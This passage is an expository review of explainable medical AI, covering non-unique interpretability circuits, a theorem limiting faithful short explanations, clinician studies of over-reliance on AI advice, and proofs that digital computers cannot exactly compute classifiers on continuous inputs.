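A circuit can be proven faithful without being the only faithful circuit. In the toy network, v₁ alone computes x₂ by copying it. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ computes x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂ and combines them to get x₂. The two circuits share no components and are different accounts of how the network works. Replacing v₂ with v₃, v₄ with v₅, or both gives three more circuits, for a total of five subset-minimal circuits.

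The usual tests don't distinguish between the five circuits. All five agree with the network on every input, and they still agree if we patch the remaining components with their values on any other input, because these values cancel. Deleting any one of the five makes the network fail, because the remaining components then always give 0. We can prefer v₁ because it is smaller, but the network computes all six components, and nothing in its behaviour makes v₁ the true explanation.

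Méloux and co-authors showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) that this also happens in trained networks. They trained small networks on logical functions and listed every possible circuit. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Listing every circuit was possible only because the networks were tiny, so the study doesn't show how many circuits would reproduce the same behaviour in a large network. But a search that returns one circuit doesn't show whether others exist.

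How much this matters depends on what the circuit is used for. An engineer who wants to switch off a behaviour can use any circuit whose removal reliably stops it. Someone who wants to infer from a circuit which method the network uses would first have to rule out the alternatives.

### Four conditions that cannot hold together

The results so far concern particular kinds of explanation. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a theorem about all of them. Four conditions cannot hold together:

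1. The AI works in a complex environment.
2. It performs well.
3. The explanation is interpretable.
4. The explanation is completely faithful to the AI's behaviour.

Their measure of complexity is C(y|x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the correct answer y when given the input x. Let Q(y|x) be the probability with which the AI gives this answer, and ℓ the length of the explanation in bits. Then, for a constant c that doesn't depend on the AI or the input,

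−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

The proof uses compression. From a completely faithful explanation, a computer can compute the probability of every possible answer. A standard code then gives each answer y a label of about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits, so likelier answers get shorter labels. An answer with probability 1/8 gets a label of about three bits. The explanation and the label together form a program that outputs y, and no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). If the answer is complex and the AI gives it a high probability, the label is short, so the explanation has to be long.

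The theorem replaces "interpretable" with "short". Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this and argue that nobody can understand an explanation too long to read. A network's own weights are a completely faithful explanation, but those of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 28 billion bits even when compressed. A person reading English text day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A short explanation isn't necessarily understandable, and it might take centuries to apply, because the theorem ignores computing time.

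The inequality is a weak constraint when the output is short. C(y|x) is never much larger than the length of y, because a program can contain the answer and print it. For a classifier that outputs "benign" or "malignant", C(y|x) is at most a small constant, so the inequality excludes nothing. For a chatbot's 300-word answer, it can require an explanation about as long as the answer, which anyone could read. The inequality becomes stricter for an explanation of a whole classifier if we apply it to many patients at once, since their diagnoses together may take many bits to describe. But nobody can compute C(y|x) in practice, as Suzuki and Wang acknowledge, so they can only conjecture that real environments are complex enough.

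An explanation is "completely faithful" if a computer can recover the AI's output probabilities from it to any desired precision. Delta-relevant sets and heatmaps don't meet this very strict condition, and their developers never intended them to. Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulation should assume that explanations are always incomplete, and that researchers should explain only the aspects of a system that matter for its use. This is sensible, but the theorem sets no limit on how accurate such partial explanations can be, and they leave that question to future work.

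## Whether explanations help clinicians notice errors

An incomplete explanation could still be useful in a clinic if it helped a doctor recognise a wrong answer. Regulators seem to expect explanations to do this. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent so that clinicians can review the reasoning. Only experiments with clinicians can show whether reviewing it helps them catch more errors.

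### Trust, accuracy and rejected errors

Some experiments on explanations measure how much clinicians say they trust the classifier. Others measure overall accuracy, the share of cases that clinicians diagnose correctly with its help. A few measure how often clinicians reject a wrong prediction, and only these test whether an explanation makes an unreliable classifier safer to use.

Clinicians' overall accuracy can rise while they catch fewer of a classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 of 100 patients. Doctors who see only its predictions correctly diagnose 81 of those 90 patients and 5 of the 10 it gets wrong, for a total of 86. When they also see explanations, they follow the classifier more readily and correctly diagnose 86 of the 90 but only 3 of the 10, for a total of 89. A doctor who always agreed with the classifier would be right about 90 patients and catch none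 of its errors.

Researchers call the habit of following wrong machine advice over-reliance or automation bias. Few studies of explanations measure it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Trust improved in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and diagnostic decisions improved in 23 of 34. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI had misjudged. Two reported a benefit, two reported harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

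The review rated only eight of the 51 studies (15.7 percent) as having a low risk of bias. This is partly because it automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, and the median study had ten. Counting positive results also ignores effect size. The larger experiments therefore deserve more weight than the totals.

### When the AI is wrong

In a 2023 study in JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and co-authors built models to rely on shortcuts. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without a model's predictions, the clinicians were 73 percent accurate. The clinicians then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a biased one, such as a model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.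 A random half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

The ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. According to the University of Michigan, the heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density, so clinicians could see a reason to be suspicious. The heatmaps' benefit of about two points was not statistically significant. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat. Even with a gain of 7.2 points, more than a third of the 11.3-point drop would have remained.

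Those participants were not radiologists, who might read a heatmap more critically. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (2023), Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues asked 92 radiologists to score both breasts in 15 mammograms on a five-point scale of suspicion. The researchers invented the "AI" suggestions and made 8 of the 30 wrong. Radiologists gave the correct score 78 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28 percent of the time when it was wrong. Adding a heatmap, with or without a bar chart of case attributes, made no significant difference.

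The gap between 78 and 28 percent may overstate the influence of the suggestions. The eight misjudged breasts may have been harder to score, and no group received a correct suggestion for them for comparison. The study is also a weak test of explanations. It divided the radiologists into seven groups of about 13, and those who could open the bar chart looked at it for more than two seconds in only 9 percent of cases. A senior radiologist had drawn the heatmaps by marking the areas most likely to be diseased, so the heatmaps did not show what any network had done.

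Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested explanations from a real network on 116 clinicians in three rounds. Their system names established signs of melanoma and outlines them on the photograph. The clinicians' balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight, was 66.2 percent unaided, 72.3 percent with the network's diagnoses, and 73.2 percent with the explanations added. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant, but trust in the system rose by about 18 percent and the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12 percent. Their agreement with the network's wrong diagnoses rose from 63 to 67.9 percent, though this could be due to chance.

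In their *Reply to* critics of this study, Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) separated the cases by whether the network was right. Between the unaided round and the round with explanations, clinicians' accuracy rose from 70 to 82 percent on the cases the network got right and fell from 49 to 34 percent on the cases it got wrong. In 146 of the cases the network got wrong, a clinician had first made the correct diagnosis, and in 64 of these the clinician abandoned it. Ordinary inconsistency between rounds explains little of this, since clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis only 7 percent of the time when the network agreed with it. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the network's advice from that of the explanations.

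The 15 best clinicians made 26 errors in 205 cases unaided and 38 with the system. Part of that increase is probably regression to the mean, because people selected for a very good first score tend to do worse the second time.

Distrusting a network doesn't reliably protect people from its errors either. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers with a network that had done well in the laboratory but was right about only 12 of the study's 21 X-ray examinations. Participants gave their own opinion, saw a heatmap, and then saw the network's diagnosis. Where the network was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59 percent to 53 after the heatmap and 49 after the diagnosis, while the qualified radiographers' accuracy fell from 69 percent to 66 and then 64. Trust also fell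 in both groups, by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The drops in accuracy where the network was wrong were not statistically significant, and 43 percent of participants viewed the images on a phone. The heatmap did significantly reduce accuracy on X-rays that showed an abnormality, but the network's diagnosis then raised it again.

### When overall accuracy improves

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, asked 35 neurosurgeons to distinguish the most aggressive grade of a brain tumour from lower grades on 25 MRI scans. For each scan, the surgeons gave their own judgment, then saw the network's prediction, and then a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction and to 88.5 percent with the heatmap, but the second gain was not significant.

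The network was right about 22 of the 25 scans, or 88 percent, so the surgeons improved only to about its level. Jin and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to surgeons adopting the network's answers, since surgeons changed their answers only when they disagreed with it. The team had picked the heatmap method that ranked as the most faithful of 16, so a better choice of method might not have helped much. The researchers think the heatmaps failed because they gave no reasons or clinical features that a doctor could use to recognise a wrong prediction. The study was unlikely to detect a modest effect on error-catching, because each surgeon saw only three scans that the network had misjudged.

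The later dermatology study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the AI's predictions alone, then the same images with explanations added. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent, with 34 dermatologists improving, 20 getting worse and 22 staying the same. The rise is statistically significant, but no group saw the images twice with predictions alone, so the second look may account for some of the gain. The rise in overall accuracy also doesn't establish that the dermatologists rejected more of the AI's errors.

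This result is compatible with the earlier one. The reported p-values imply a margin of error of about two points for each study, so a true gain of around two points would fit both.

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which might be easier to check than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, an older model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from text and scans. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was correct.

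| Output | GPT-4's first answer correct | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81 to 90% | 25 to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75 to 88% | 63 to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 91 to 94% | 30% |

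Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis. Their accuracy improved more because they followed correct diagnoses more often, and because GPT-4 was right about one more case when it wrote out its reasoning.

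They also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained a mistake (94 percent) than when it was sound (91 percent), which suggests they were not checking the reasoning carefully. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the other formats remained after the team adjusted for whether GPT-4's answers were correct. It was no longer statistically significant when the team kept only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, but this excluded the cases where the format could matter most.

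The most worrying result is for the ranked list. Naming five diagnoses may give the impression that no others are possible, even though the list looks like good medical practice because doctors routinely consider several. The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so asking them which one they found useful would not have revealed the problem.

### What could reconcile the results

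The type of explanation matters because clinicians need something they can compare with their own knowledge. A heatmap that highlights the lower left of a mole doesn't show which feature there affected the prediction. If a dermatologist finds a real sign of melanoma in that area, she may assume the network used it, even though a ruler or skin marking in the same place could have produced the prediction. A named sign, such as "grey patterns", is more specific and therefore easier to reject.

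Ud Din and colleagues favour explanations that use clinical concepts or examples. Both studies in which explanations improved safety belong to the second group. One presented arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar earlier cases, which raised accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. But the studies had only 10 and 16 participants. The strongest study of example-based explanations had 118 participants, but they were not experts, and the reported benefits were in understanding, trust and satisfaction. Such explanations are promising, but there is little evidence so far that they prevent errors.

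Expertise probably affects both how much people need the advice and how well they can judge the reasons given for it. In the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, experienced users of dermoscopy (skin examination with a magnifying instrument) tended to gain more from the explanations. Those who rarely performed it did best with the plain predictions and lost the most accuracy with explanations added. Among the radiographers, students changed their minds more often than qualified staff. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports a similar pattern for AI help in general from a 2026 brain MRI study by Severin Schramm and colleagues. The more experienced the 12 readers were, the less they benefited from a language model's suggestions.

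The studies also differed in when clinicians saw the advice. The neurosurgeons made a diagnosis before seeing any, which preserves an independent opinion but may make them reluctant to revise it. Spitzer's radiologists could read the AI's output before forming a view. Earlier research suggests that advice improves accuracy more when it comes before the first hypothesis. However, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite work on older detection software in which radiologists who had the computer's marks from the start read faster but were less thorough and missed more disease.

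The share of wrong predictions affects what a study can find. It was 12 percent for the neurosurgeons, 27 percent in the mammography pilot, 43 percent for the radiographers, and by design much higher for Jabbour's biased models. When few predictions are wrong, even a large improvement in catching them hardly changes overall accuracy. If each neurosurgeon had caught one more of the network's three errors, their accuracy would have risen by only four percentage points. When many are wrong, participants may become more suspicious than they would be in a hospital, where a good system might be right for weeks at a time. The mammography pilot limited the number and size of the errors for this reason.

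### A check on the machine or a source of false confidence

Explanations could help clinicians catch a network's errors because clinicians have knowledge that the network lacks. A doctor who learns that a pneumonia prediction depends on bone density has grounds to reject it, and an accuracy figure could not give the doctor those grounds for an individual patient. Jabbour's heatmaps failed as a check, but that doesn't refute this argument, because clinicians may not have understood what the highlighted bones meant. Training, or a sentence naming the feature, might have changed the result.

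Explanations may instead mostly make advice more persuasive. Among the 116 dermatology clinicians, trust rose without a clear rise in accuracy, which is consistent with this interpretation. Two studies in the review are also consistent with it. In one, ten clinicians followed the AI 86 percent of the time, even on cases where its classification had been made wrong on purpose. In the other, adding more detailed explanations reduced the diagnostic accuracy of 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer.

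More trust is sometimes justified, however. The network in the 2024 dermatology study was right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for clinicians working unaided. When clinicians saw its explanations, they kept a wrong diagnosis against correct advice in 160 cases and gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one in 64. They would have been more accurate on average if they had always followed the network. But a doctor who always follows the network cannot correct its errors, so an explanation that increases agreement can improve average accuracy and still make doctors less likely to catch the network's mistakes.

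Explanations cannot help clinicians notice errors if clinicians ignore them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a simulation in which intensive-care doctors examined six mannequin patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The doctors did not look at the explanations more when the AI's advice was unsafe, according to a review by Ud Din and colleagues. The review found only four studies in real or nearly real clinical care. One, across three centres, reported significantly better diagnoses. In another, 45 emergency physicians saw an accurate network's predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

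## Why a digital computer cannot exactly compute most classifiers on continuous inputs

Clinicians miss many of a classifier's errors, so ideally the classifier would make none. More data and better training can remove some errors, but when the inputs vary continuously, no program can classify every input correctly, except in special cases. The proof uses a theory of computing with real numbers that is much older than deep learning.

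### Turing machines and computable numbers

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a finite list of rules. A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, but otherwise it can compute exactly what an ordinary computer can. If no Turing machine can solve a problem, no digital computer can solve it either, however fast.

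A number such as π has infinitely many digits, so no machine can finish writing it down. The theory therefore works with approximations. A real number x is computable if some program, given any whole number k, returns a fraction qₖ with |x − qₖ| ≤ 2⁻ᵏ. For π, the program can add up the series 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …). The error is always smaller than the next term, so 2,048 terms are enough for k = 10.

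Most real numbers are not computable, because there are only as many programs as whole numbers, and there are more real numbers than that. *Computability and analysis* (Avigad and Brattka, 2012) describes how Ernst Specker constructed an uncomputable one in 1949. In one version, we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let s be the sum of 2⁻ⁿ for every program n that eventually stops. A computer can run all the programs side by side and add each term when its program stops, so its total approaches s. But it can't compute how far the total still is from s, because it could then work out which programs never stop. Deciding whether a given program ever stops is the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can solve in every case.

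### Computable functions

A function f is computable in the Borel–Turing sense if a single Turing machine can approximate f(x) to any accuracy, for every computable x in the domain, from any valid sequence of approximations of x. The score z of the toy network for moles is computable in this sense. Errors in the measurements grow at most fourfold in the score, so to get the score to within 2⁻ᵏ, the machine can read both measurements to within 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺²⁾ and do the arithmetic with the resulting fractions.

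Banach–Mazur computability is a weaker requirement than Borel–Turing computability. A sequence of numbers is computable if one program can approximate any member of it to any accuracy. A function is Banach–Mazur computable if it turns every computable sequence into a computable sequence. Squaring, for example, turns 1, 1/2, 1/3, … into 1, 1/4, 1/9, …, and a program can produce both. Each resulting sequence needs a program, but the programs for different sequences may have nothing in common. Every Borel–Turing computable function is also Banach–Mazur computable, but Peter Hertling found that some Banach–Mazur computable functions are not Borel–Turing computable. The weaker notion is useful for proving impossibility, since a function that is not Banach–Mazur computable is not computable under the other usual definitions either.

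### Why a computable function cannot jump

Émile Borel observed around 1912 that a computable function must be continuous. This is because a machine has to give its answer after reading only finitely many approximations of its input. Suppose it returns the class of x after reading the fractions q₁ to q₂₀, each twice as accurate as it needs to be. Then these fractions are also valid approximations of every number within 2⁻²¹ of x. The machine returns the same class for all of those numbers, so the class cannot change at x.

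Suppose a classifier puts x in class 1 if x is at least 1/2, and in class 0 otherwise. Let the input be 1/2, with the approximations 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and so on. A correct machine must return "class 1" at some point, say after ten approximations. But 1/2 − 2⁻¹⁰, about 0.499, belongs to class 0 and can have the same first ten approximations, so the machine wrongly returns "class 1" for it too. A machine could instead wait for an approximation that rules out one of the classes, but for the input 1/2 it would wait forever.

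Examining the program that produces the approximations can settle the class in some cases, such as when the program plainly prints 1/2 every time, but not in general. Let xₙ be 1/2 − 2⁻ᵗ if program n stops after t steps, and 1/2 if it never stops. This sequence is computable, because we can approximate xₙ to within 2⁻ᵏ by running program n for k steps, then returning the exact value if it has stopped and 1/2 if it hasn't. The class of xₙ is 0 if program n stops and 1 if it doesn't, so a program that computed these classes would solve the halting problem. The threshold classifier is therefore not even Banach–Mazur computable. The halting problem is also the only obstacle here. According to *Revising Type-2 Computation and Degrees of Discontinuity*, the sign function, which jumps at zero, becomes computable for a machine that can look up solutions to the halting problem.

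### Every non-constant classifier on an interval

Other classifiers have the same difficulty. Suppose some machine computes a classifier on an interval, and the classifier gives different classes to two computable numbers a and b. We can then find a jump by bisection. The machine classifies the midpoint of a and b. The midpoint's class differs from that of at least one of them, so we can keep a half whose ends have different classes and repeat the step on it.

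In the toy network, when the diameter is 0.6, a darkness of 0.63 leads to "send home" and 0.64 to "refer". The midpoint 0.635 leads to "refer", so we keep the interval from 0.63 to 0.635. Its midpoint 0.6325 leads to "send home", so we keep 0.6325 to 0.635. The intervals converge to 19/30, or 0.6333…, where the score is exactly zero.

In general the intervals shrink to a single number c. A machine carries out every step, so c is computable. Inputs with different classes lie arbitrarily close to c, so the classifier is discontinuous there. But a computable function can't be discontinuous at a computable number, so the machine we assumed cannot exist. The argument also works for Banach–Mazur computability, which is a weaker notion. All the possible midpoints form one computable sequence, so their classes do too, and Stanisław Mazur proved that Banach–Mazur computable functions are continuous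 on the computable numbers.

Bisection also works for images. If we gradually blend a photograph classified as benign into one classified as malignant, the blends form a straight line between the two, and on this line the classifier behaves like a classifier on an interval. The result therefore holds for every convex domain, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of all images with brightness values from 0 to 255 is convex if the values can be any real numbers in that range.

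A classifier can be uncomputable even if its jump is not at a computable number. Suppose the threshold is Specker's number s, which is not computable, instead of 1/2. No computable input equals s, so the class is constant near each computable input, and the classifier is continuous on the computable numbers. It is still not computable, because if it were, we could compute s by bisection.

### Semi-decidable classes

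Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, a paper that Kutyniok co-wrote, characterise the classifiers that a digital computer can compute. They use the notion of a semi-decidable set. A set is semi-decidable within a domain if a program can confirm every member in finite time and never confirms a non-member. For non-members the program may run forever. (Read literally, the paper's formal definition is so loose that every set satisfies it, but its explanation in words has this meaning.)

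The set of numbers above 1/2 is semi-decidable, because a program can read approximations until some qₖ is greater than 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ and then stop. The set of numbers that are at least 1/2 is not semi-decidable, because no finite number of approximations can confirm that 1/2 belongs to it. The set of numbers below s is semi-decidable, since the growing total eventually exceeds each of them. The set of numbers above s is not, because a program that confirmed its members would let us compute s by closing in on it from both sides.

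*Continuously Ordered Hierarchies of Algorithmic Information in Digital Twinning and Signal Processing* (Böck, Boche and Fitzek, 2025) describes a use for such one-sided programs in safety engineering. In a "GO" check, a system may operate only after a program has confirmed that it is safe. It is acceptable for the program to run forever on a borderline case, because the system then stays off.

Boche and colleagues show that a classifier is computable exactly when each of its classes is semi-decidable within the domain. If a machine computes the classifier, we can confirm that an input belongs to a class by running the machine and checking its answer. Conversely, if every class has a program that stops exactly when the input belongs to that class, we can run all the programs in turn, a few steps at a time. Each input belongs to exactly one class, so exactly one program will stop, and it identifies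 the class.

Boche and colleagues call it a Type 1 failure when no algorithm solves a problem correctly on all its inputs. The 2024 preprint of *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* describes this as every algorithm giving an incorrect answer to some input, while the journal version says only that no algorithm is guaranteed to give a correct one. The later wording is better because the cautious program for the threshold never gives a wrong answer and fails only by running forever.

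#### Adding a class for "none of these"

Adding a class for unfamiliar inputs can make a computable classifier uncomputable. Suppose the domain consists of the numbers between 0 and 1, which form class 1, and those between 2 and 3, which form class 2. A program can classify any input by checking whether an approximation accurate to within 1/4 is above or below 1.5. Now suppose the input can be any number between 0 and 3, and numbers outside the two original classes belong to a third class, "none of these". The domain is now an interval and the classifier isn't constant, so it is not computable. Computability fails at 1 and 2, where the original classes meet the new one.

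Boche and colleagues state this for all connected domains, which is slightly too general. A domain could be connected only through points that are not computable, and a program never has to classify those. Intervals and convex domains do not have this problem. The result matters in practice because developers often want a classifier to reject images of the wrong kind, such as a photograph of a thumb instead of a mole. If the rejected images can change continuously into acceptable ones, no program can separate the two exactly.

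### Classes that touch outside the domain

A classifier can be computable even if two of its classes are at distance zero, meaning that they contain inputs arbitrarily close to each other. Boche and colleagues wrongly state in their Proposition 3.5 that such a classifier is never computable. For example, let class 1 be the numbers between 0 and 1, and class 2 the numbers between 1 and 2, with 1 itself outside the domain. The distance between the classes is zero, but a program can tell them apart by reading approximations qₖ of the input until one differs from 1 by more than 2⁻ᵏ. This takes at most 11 approximations for the input 0.999 and at most 21 for 0.999999. The program always finishes because the input is never equal to 1. Avigad and Brattka attribute the general fact to the logician H. Gordon Rice, who proved that a program can decide which of two unequal computable numbers is larger.

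The paper's other results also contradict the proposition. According to its appendix, a set is semi-decidable if a program can list intervals with rational centres and radii that together make up the set. Each of the two classes is a single interval of this kind, so both are semi-decidable, which makes the classifier computable by the paper's characterisation.

The claim is the same in the 2024 preprint and the 2025 journal version. It also appears as a theorem in *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act* (2024), a companion paper by the same group, which derives it from remarks about connected domains. Those remarks don't apply to a domain with a hole at 1. What remains true is that a classifier is not computable if at least one of these conditions holds:

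- The domain is an interval or a convex set, and two computable inputs have different classes.
- The domain contains a computable input that has computable inputs of another class arbitrarily close to it.

So whether a program can compute the classifier exactly depends on whether the domain includes the boundary between the classes. A gap between the classes also limits how long the program can take. With classes from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, one approximation is always enough. If the domain leaves out only the boundary, the program always stops, but no fixed number of approximations is enough for every input.

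The mistake barely affects the main conclusion, because if the domain is the set of all images with real brightness values, the first condition holds for every classifier that gives at least two images different answers. But the companion paper's claim that classes must be "strictly separated" is too strong.

### Whether the premises hold in practice

#### The inputs are real numbers

A digital photograph is a finite list of whole numbers, so there are only finitely many possible photographs of a given size. A program could in principle store the correct class of each one in a table. Boche and colleagues prove this, but they argue that the original problem often concerns something continuous, such as the mole rather than its photograph, and that someone would still have to show that the rounded problem faithfully represents the original one.

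The difficulty also depends on how the machine receives a number. If the input arrives as an exact fraction, such as 511/1024, a program can easily compare it with 1/2. *Denjoy, Demuth, and Density* (2013) notes that functions which are computable only on fractions need not be continuous. The threshold classifier is an example. The difficulty arises when the machine receives only approximations of the input, even if the input equals a simple fraction.

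Much of numerical mathematics assumes an idealised computer called the real RAM, which stores real numbers exactly and compares them in one step. The threshold classifier is trivial to compute on it. But actual computers work with finite precision, and Böck and colleagues point out that a proof about the real RAM therefore doesn't guarantee anything about a program running on real hardware. Proofs about Turing machines do carry over, as long as the hardware works correctly.

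#### Every input counts

The cautious threshold program correctly classifies every number except 1/2, on which it never stops. If a measurement has a continuous distribution, the probability that it equals exactly 1/2 is zero. One could therefore object that the failure described by the theorem will never affect a patient.

For the threshold, this objection is largely correct. The remaining problem is time, because inputs close to 1/2 need many approximations. If the program has to stop after 20, the undecided inputs all lie within 2⁻¹⁹ of 1/2 and make up less than four millionths of the interval from 0 to 1. An error of 0.01 in measuring a mole's darkness is about 5,000 times as large as 2⁻¹⁹, so it would affect far more patients.

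Boche and colleagues reply that the size of the failure set describes the whole domain, while they want a guarantee for each individual input. This reply is weak for the threshold, because the cautious program never gives a wrong answer, so each patient who receives an answer can rely on it. Their appendix also mentions a program that always stops but may be wrong on a set of inputs with probability below 2⁻ⁿ, where the user chooses n. For the threshold, a program can do this by comparing a sufficiently accurate approximation with 1/2.

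The failure can be much larger for other classifiers. Suppose we list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and place an interval of length 1/4 around the first, 1/16 around the second, 1/64 around the third, and so on. Class 1 consists of all numbers between 0 and 1 that lie in these intervals, and class 2 is the rest. The intervals have a total length of at most 1/3, so class 2 makes up at least two thirds of the domain. But every number in class 2 has fractions arbitrarily close to it, and all of those fractions are in class 1, so a computer cannot confirm from any finite number of approximations that an input belongs to class 2.

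This example allows all real numbers as inputs, as does the variant of the theory that Boche and colleagues call the oracle model. Their main results cover only computable inputs, and this restriction can hide a program's errors on other inputs. Georg Kreisel and Daniel Lacombe showed that a program can list intervals that contain every computable number but have an arbitrarily small total length. If such intervals, with a total length of 0.01, form class 1, then a program that always returns "class 1" is right about every computable input but wrong about at least 99 percent of the numbers between 0 and 1.

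Medical classes probably don't look like this. But the threshold example doesn't show that the failure is negligible for every classifier, because that depends on the shape of the boundary.

#### The answer must be exact

Accepting a small numerical error doesn't help if the output must be a class. If the classes are numbered 0 and 1, an approximation that is always off by less than 1/2 could be rounded to the correct class, so it is just as impossible to compute as the exact classifier.

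Boche and colleagues trace the failure to the step that turns features into classes. The feature map before it can be computable, as it is in the toy network, so it helps to leave out the final step and report the score. A dermatologist could then see that a mole's score is 0.000, give or take 0.001. She would still have to decide what to do, but she would know that the case is borderline.

Another solution is to accept either class near the boundary. Suppose the answer must be 1 for numbers of at least 0.51 and 0 for numbers up to 0.49, with either answer acceptable in between. A program can read q₇, which is accurate to within 0.008, and return 1 if it is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The program always stops and gives an acceptable answer, but its answer for a borderline input can depend on which approximations it receives, so the same mole might get different answers on different occasions.

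Turing made a similar change to his own theory. He originally defined a computable number as one whose digits a machine can write down. But a machine that receives the approximations 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and so on can't safely choose the first binary digit, because the number may be slightly above or below 1/2. In 1937 he published a correction that used overlapping intervals, an idea he credited to the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

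The demand for exactness also weakens the legal conclusions. *A Computability Approach to Legal Requirements of the EU AI Act* suggests that digital hardware may be unable to satisfy requirements such as transparency and the right to explanation, but acknowledges that this depends on a strict notion of trustworthiness that requires provably correct results. The Act itself requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which a classifier that fails only extremely close to a boundary could easily meet.

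#### The true boundary is sharp

The theorem assumes that every input has exactly one correct class, which is doubtful for many images. If we gradually blend a photograph of a benign mole into one of a malignant mole, there may be no point at which the correct diagnosis changes. It might be more accurate to assign each image a probability of cancer. That probability could change continuously with the image, in which case the argument about jumps would not rule out computing it.

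One can reply that medical decisions are discrete even when the underlying facts are not. Suppose a hospital refers every patient with a nodule of at least 6 millimetres. This rule has a sharp boundary, and no program can apply it exactly to every real-valued diameter. But a nodule of 5.9999999 millimetres is medically no different from one of 6 millimetres, so an error there would do no harm. Boundaries are most clearly sharp when people set them by convention, and errors right at those boundaries usually matter least.

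The companion paper acknowledges that the impossibility depends on how one describes the problem mathematically. In a well-known example from physics, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a computable wave that becomes non-computable after one unit of time under the standard wave equation. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong later showed that the solution is computable if one describes waves in a physically realistic way. A proof of non-computability may therefore depend more on the chosen mathematical description than on the thing described.

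### A limit on every digital method

These proofs are not specific to neural networks and apply equally to decision trees, hand-written rules and any future method for digital computers. Even the threshold classifier, which needs no training, cannot be computed exactly. Yannik Böck presented related results on support-vector machines, an older type of classifier, in a poster summarised in *Workshop on Information Theory and Related Fields* (2024). Similar failures occur outside machine learning, for example in the equations studied in *Singular Linear Differential-Algebraic Equations with Constant Coefficients Necessarily Admit Non-Computable Solutions* (2026).

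The theorem therefore gives no reason to replace a neural network with another digital method. It also doesn't explain why networks have failed in hospitals. Nothing suggests that the X-rays the COVID-19 networks misjudged lay exactly on a boundary between healthy and ill. Boche and colleagues write that it is unclear how much non-computability limits performance in practice.

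## Whether a classifier can signal that its answer is wrong

A classifier that fails only on rare borderline inputs would be safe to use if it gave a warning every time it failed. With two classes, giving a warning exactly when the answer is wrong is as hard as computing the right answer. Warnings might be easier for numerical estimates, since a program can sometimes detect that an estimate is poor without computing a better one.

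### Exit flags

An exit flag is an algorithm's signal that its answer on the present input may be wrong. Boche and colleagues define a perfect flag for a function f, which gives the true answers, and a program that computes an estimate f̂. The user chooses a tolerance ε, and the flag is

Γ(x) = 1 if |f(x) − f̂(x)| < ε, and 0 otherwise.

They also define two one-sided flags. The first confirms whenever an answer is within the tolerance, but may run forever if it isn't. The second does the same for answers outside the tolerance.

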